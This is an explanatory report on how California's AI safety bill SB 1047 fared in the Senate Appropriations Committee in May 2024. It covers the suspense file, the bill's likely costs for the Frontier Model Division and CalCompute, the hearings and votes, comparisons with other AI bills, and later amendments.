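SB 1047 reached the Senate Appropriations Committee at a bad time for new spending. On 10 May 2024, Governor Newsom put the state's budget shortfall at about $45 billion, or $27.6 billion after measures the Legislature had approved in April. Neither policy committee had looked closely at what the bill's new office and public computing cluster would cost.

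### How the suspense file works

The Senate Appropriations Committee places a bill on its suspense file if it would cost at least $50,000 in a year from the General Fund, the state's main account for tax revenue, or at least $150,000 from other state funds. The committee holds the bills there so that it can compare them all at once against the money available. Because these thresholds are very low relative to a budget of nearly $300 billion, hundreds of bills go on the file.

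Committee staff publish an analysis of each bill's cost, based largely on what the affected departments tell them. The bill then has a public hearing, where its author may present it or waive the presentation. If its cost meets a threshold, the chair moves it to the suspense file.

Next, the chair and staff privately decide, in consultation with Senate leaders, which bills will survive, and they do not have to explain their choices. The committee then announces the results at a single hearing without testimony or debate. It can pass a bill unchanged, pass it with amendments (often to reduce its cost), or hold it. Members cast no recorded vote on a bill they hold. Because 2024 was the second year of a two-year session and the deadline for fiscal committees was 17 May, a Senate bill held that week was effectively dead.

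Low-cost bills avoid the suspense file. On 6 May the committee voted immediately on SB 1350, which called for recommendations from a state department on protecting domestic workers from injury. The department expected a one-time cost of $75,000, which is above the General Fund threshold, so the money would presumably have come from another fund.

### What the bill would have cost

The Appropriations Committee's staff issued fiscal analyses of SB 1047 on 3 and 16 May, according to BillSponsor. The dollar amounts in them could not be found, but the estimated cost must have met at least one of the suspense file's thresholds, because the committee's chair, Anna Caballero, treated the bill as a candidate for the file.

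The bill's text shows which public bodies would have had new work and whether that work would have been temporary or ongoing. The table sorts the work by type and does not include the staff's cost estimates.

| Body or project | One-time work | Yearly or recurring work | Costs that nobody could know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology, through the Frontier Model Division | Set up the office, draft jury instructions, issue the first technical guidance by July 2026 | Review certifications, publish incident reports, consult advisory committees, update guidance | How many developers would file, and how much checking their filings would need |
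| Department of Justice | Prepare to enforce a new law | Handle employees' disclosures and the division's advice on violations | Investigations and lawsuits |
| Courts | Consider the proposed jury instructions | None certain | The number and length of cases |
| CalCompute | Pay consultants to plan the cluster | Report to the Legislature, and later staff the cluster | Building and running the cluster |

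The division's costs were the most predictable, since it had to do most of its tasks whether or not anyone broke the law. The costs to the Department of Justice and the courts depended on violations. Because the bill covered only a handful of companies, there might have been no lawsuits for years, but a single case about whether a company could reasonably have excluded a catastrophic capability would have required expensive expert witnesses.

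CalCompute was the hardest part to price. The bill called for a cloud platform that the state fully owned and hosted, with staff to run it and train its users. Under the bill, the consultants would recommend the cluster's scope and estimate what such platforms cost, so in May 2024 nobody knew how large it would be. The state would have owed nothing for CalCompute until a budget act funded it.

The Department of Technology could also have accepted private donations for CalCompute. In comments reproduced by CalMatters, the Future of Life Institute warned that these would probably come from the large technology companies the bill regulated, and could give them influence over the project. It wanted the state to use public money where possible, which would have reduced the savings from donations.

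Fees could have covered the division's costs but probably little else. The division could charge developers only for the cost of administering the section of law that created it. CalCompute was in a different section, and the fee clause did not mention lawsuits or the courts.

Timing was also a problem. By Wiener's account, no model yet met the bill's computing threshold, so the division might have had few developers to charge when it opened, and the state would have had to cover its initial costs. The fees could have been manageable for developers later. If, hypothetically, five developers had equally split an annual cost of $10 million, each would have paid $2 million, or 2 percent of the $100 million that Wiener said it would cost to train a covered model.

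The staff's analysis of 3 May also described SB 1047 as one of a handful of AI bills that session, many of which would "require duplicative work" and could give the Legislature inconsistent recommendations. This concern was reasonable for the group as a whole. SB 893, for example, overlapped with CalCompute by proposing an AI research hub that would share public resources with universities and companies. But no other bill in the group would have required the state to review safety certifications from the developers of the largest models.

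The bill's opponents offered only one dollar figure, which was their own estimate. In the letter of 8 May, SIIA's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the industry coalition predicted costs to the state "in the realm of tens of millions of dollars". It named the division and CalCompute as sources of cost but gave no breakdown and did not say whether the figure was a total or a yearly amount. It also left out the fees and the condition that CalCompute needed a budget act. The coalition said the bill would also drive investment out of California and reduce future tax revenue, but gave no figure for either effect.

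### The hearing of 6 May

The bill's first Appropriations hearing lasted only moments. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for 6 May lists 99 measures, with SB 1047 third. It also lists Wiener among the committee's seven members because he was sitting in for Angelique Ashby that day.

According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), Caballero announced that only three measures were eligible to pass that morning and that every other bill's author had waived presentation. Wiener's silence on SB 1047 was therefore routine. Caballero asked witnesses to discuss only the fiscal side of each bill. The Department of Finance, which advises the governor on the budget, had no file on any of the measures and sent nobody, so the committee did not hear the administration's view of the cost.

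Chris Micheli, representing the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, was the only witness on SB 1047. He supported it in a single sentence that did not mention money. Caballero asked for opponents and none came forward. Opposing groups had little reason to appear, since a short speech on 6 May was unlikely to affect a decision that others would make in private over the next ten days. The coalition sent its letter on 8 May.

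Caballero then moved the bill to the suspense file "without objection". LegiScan records this as a vote of 7 to 0, but the transcript shows no roll call on the bill. The seven apparently include Wiener, whose bill it was.

### The vote of 16 May

The California Senate Appropriations Committee headed the agenda for the second hearing "Suspense - for vote only - authors need not be present". It dealt with 341 bills that afternoon, and its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) is time-stamped 3.50 pm. SB 1047 passed as amended by 5 votes to 0.

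Caballero, Ashby, Josh Becker, Steven Bradford and Aisha Wahab, all Democrats, voted for the bill. The committee's two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, had no vote recorded. The Senate's floor analysis of 20 May, which CalMatters reproduces, gives these names along with those from the two earlier committees. All of the supporters but Becker had already voted for the bill in an earlier committee, and Ashby had done so in both.

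The same analysis confirms that Dodd and Wilk voted for the bill in the Governmental Organization Committee on 23 April, as their remarks had suggested. It lists no vote by Archuleta, who had moved the bill, or by Jones and Seyarto, who also sat on that committee.

### What changed in the text

The California Senate's summary for 16 May records only that the Senate amended the bill that day, and no full list of the changes could be found. The amendments cannot have altered the main April definitions or the developers' duties before training, because both were still in place when the Assembly began to amend the bill in June. The floor analysis of the amended text still includes a state body to oversee developers and a public computing cluster, so the committee had not removed either of the main new costs.

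Some of the division's tasks were dropped that spring. The April bill would have had the division run confidential forums where developers could share ways of managing risk, give the Legislature technical advice on AI bills, and monitor both AI safety risks and the markets for AI models. None of these tasks was in the text that the Assembly's privacy committee marked up in June. Removing them would have been a typical Appropriations amendment, because it would have saved staff time without changing what developers had to do. But Wiener's amendments of 30 April or the Assembly's of 5 June could also have removed them.

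If the committee did cut these tasks, it probably saved little money, because the division would still have had its main tasks, the ones that needed specialists.

### How other AI bills fared

The committee decided several other AI bills on the same day. The table gives its results for five of them beside SB 1047.

| Bill | Author | Main proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 892 | Padilla | Standards for AI services that the state buys | Passed, 7–0 |
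| SB 893 | Padilla | A state AI research hub | Passed, 7–0 |
| SB 896 | Dodd | Reports on generative AI and rules for its use by state agencies | Passed as amended, 7–0 |
| SB 942 | Becker | Labels and detection tools for AI-generated content | Passed as amended, 5–0 |
| SB 970 | Ashby | Warnings to users of tools that make synthetic images, video or voices | Held |
| SB 1047 | Wiener | Safety duties for developers of the largest models | Passed as amended, 5–0 |

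The Republicans supported the three bills that mainly concerned the state's own use of AI or its research. They withheld their votes on SB 942 and SB 1047, which both put duties on AI companies. This may reflect a dislike of regulation, but they voted outright against some of Wiener's other bills, including one to protect freelance workers.

Most bills survived, so SB 1047's survival does not show that the committee saw something special in it. Of the first 201 bills on the results list, from SB 892 to SB 1222, the committee held 51, or about a quarter. Wiener's influence did not save all 11 of his bills in that range. The committee held SB 912, on field tests for drugs, and SB 1012, which would have regulated psychedelic therapy. Like SB 1047, SB 1012 would have set up a new system of state regulation, so its failure shows that SB 1047 was also at risk.

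A seat on the committee and business support did not guarantee success either. Ashby lost SB 970 even though she was a member and Micheli had spoken for the bill on 6 May on behalf of the same chamber of commerce that supported SB 1047.

The committee had held Dodd's proposed Office of Artificial Intelligence and two related bills from 2019, one to set up a working group on AI in business and the other a commission on technology and equity. This history would have given Wiener more reason to worry. SB 1047, unlike Dodd's bill, had fees that could eventually pay for its new office. Its most expensive project would also start only if certain conditions were met. Both features would have made the bill easier to pass in a year of deficits, but the committee did not publish its reasons, so there is no evidence that they were decisive. Four members had also already voted for the bill on its merits,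 which could explain the result without any judgment about cost.

### What happened to the division and CalCompute

The Frontier Model Division was still in the bill when it left the Senate's suspense file. In June the Assembly's privacy committee proposed moving the division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its own suspense file on 7 August and passed it on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3, with amendments that removed the division.

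The final text sent developers' compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General instead. The Government Operations Agency was to write the regulations for the board to approve. This avoided the cost of a separate office, but its work still had to be done. The amendments also deleted the division's power to charge fees and the fund that would have held them, so the agency and the Attorney General would have needed other funding.

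Later amendments also scaled back CalCompute. The May version of the bill required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster, while the final version called for a consortium to write a framework for one by 1 January 2026, and even that depended on a budget act. The bill's commitments were therefore considerably cheaper when Newsom vetoed it than when the Senate approved it.

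SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, again included a plan for CalCompute, and a 2025 fiscal analysis published by the California Legislature gives some idea of the costs. The Government Operations Agency could not break down its estimate for the planning work, but expected to use contract workers because the deadline was short. Expenses for the consortium's members might add thousands or low tens of thousands of dollars. The analysis lists the University of California's possible cost of running the cluster as unknown but potentially significant. If the state could not price the cluster in 2025, after another year of work on the idea, any figure for it in May 2024 would have been largely a guess.

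The best comparison for the division is a proposed state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which gives the Legislature nonpartisan fiscal advice, estimated in January that setting up and running the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The coalition's prediction for SB 1047 was in the same range, so it was not absurd. But the division would have had no power to license developers or approve their models, so it might well have cost less than a full regulatory commission.

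The office also expected fees, assessments and penalties to cover most of the commission's costs, whereas the coalition had written as if the state would pay the full cost of SB 1047. The office was more cautious than the coalition about tax revenue. It accepted that AI companies might change their research or investment in response to oversight, which could affect the tax they paid, but it was uncertain whether they would.
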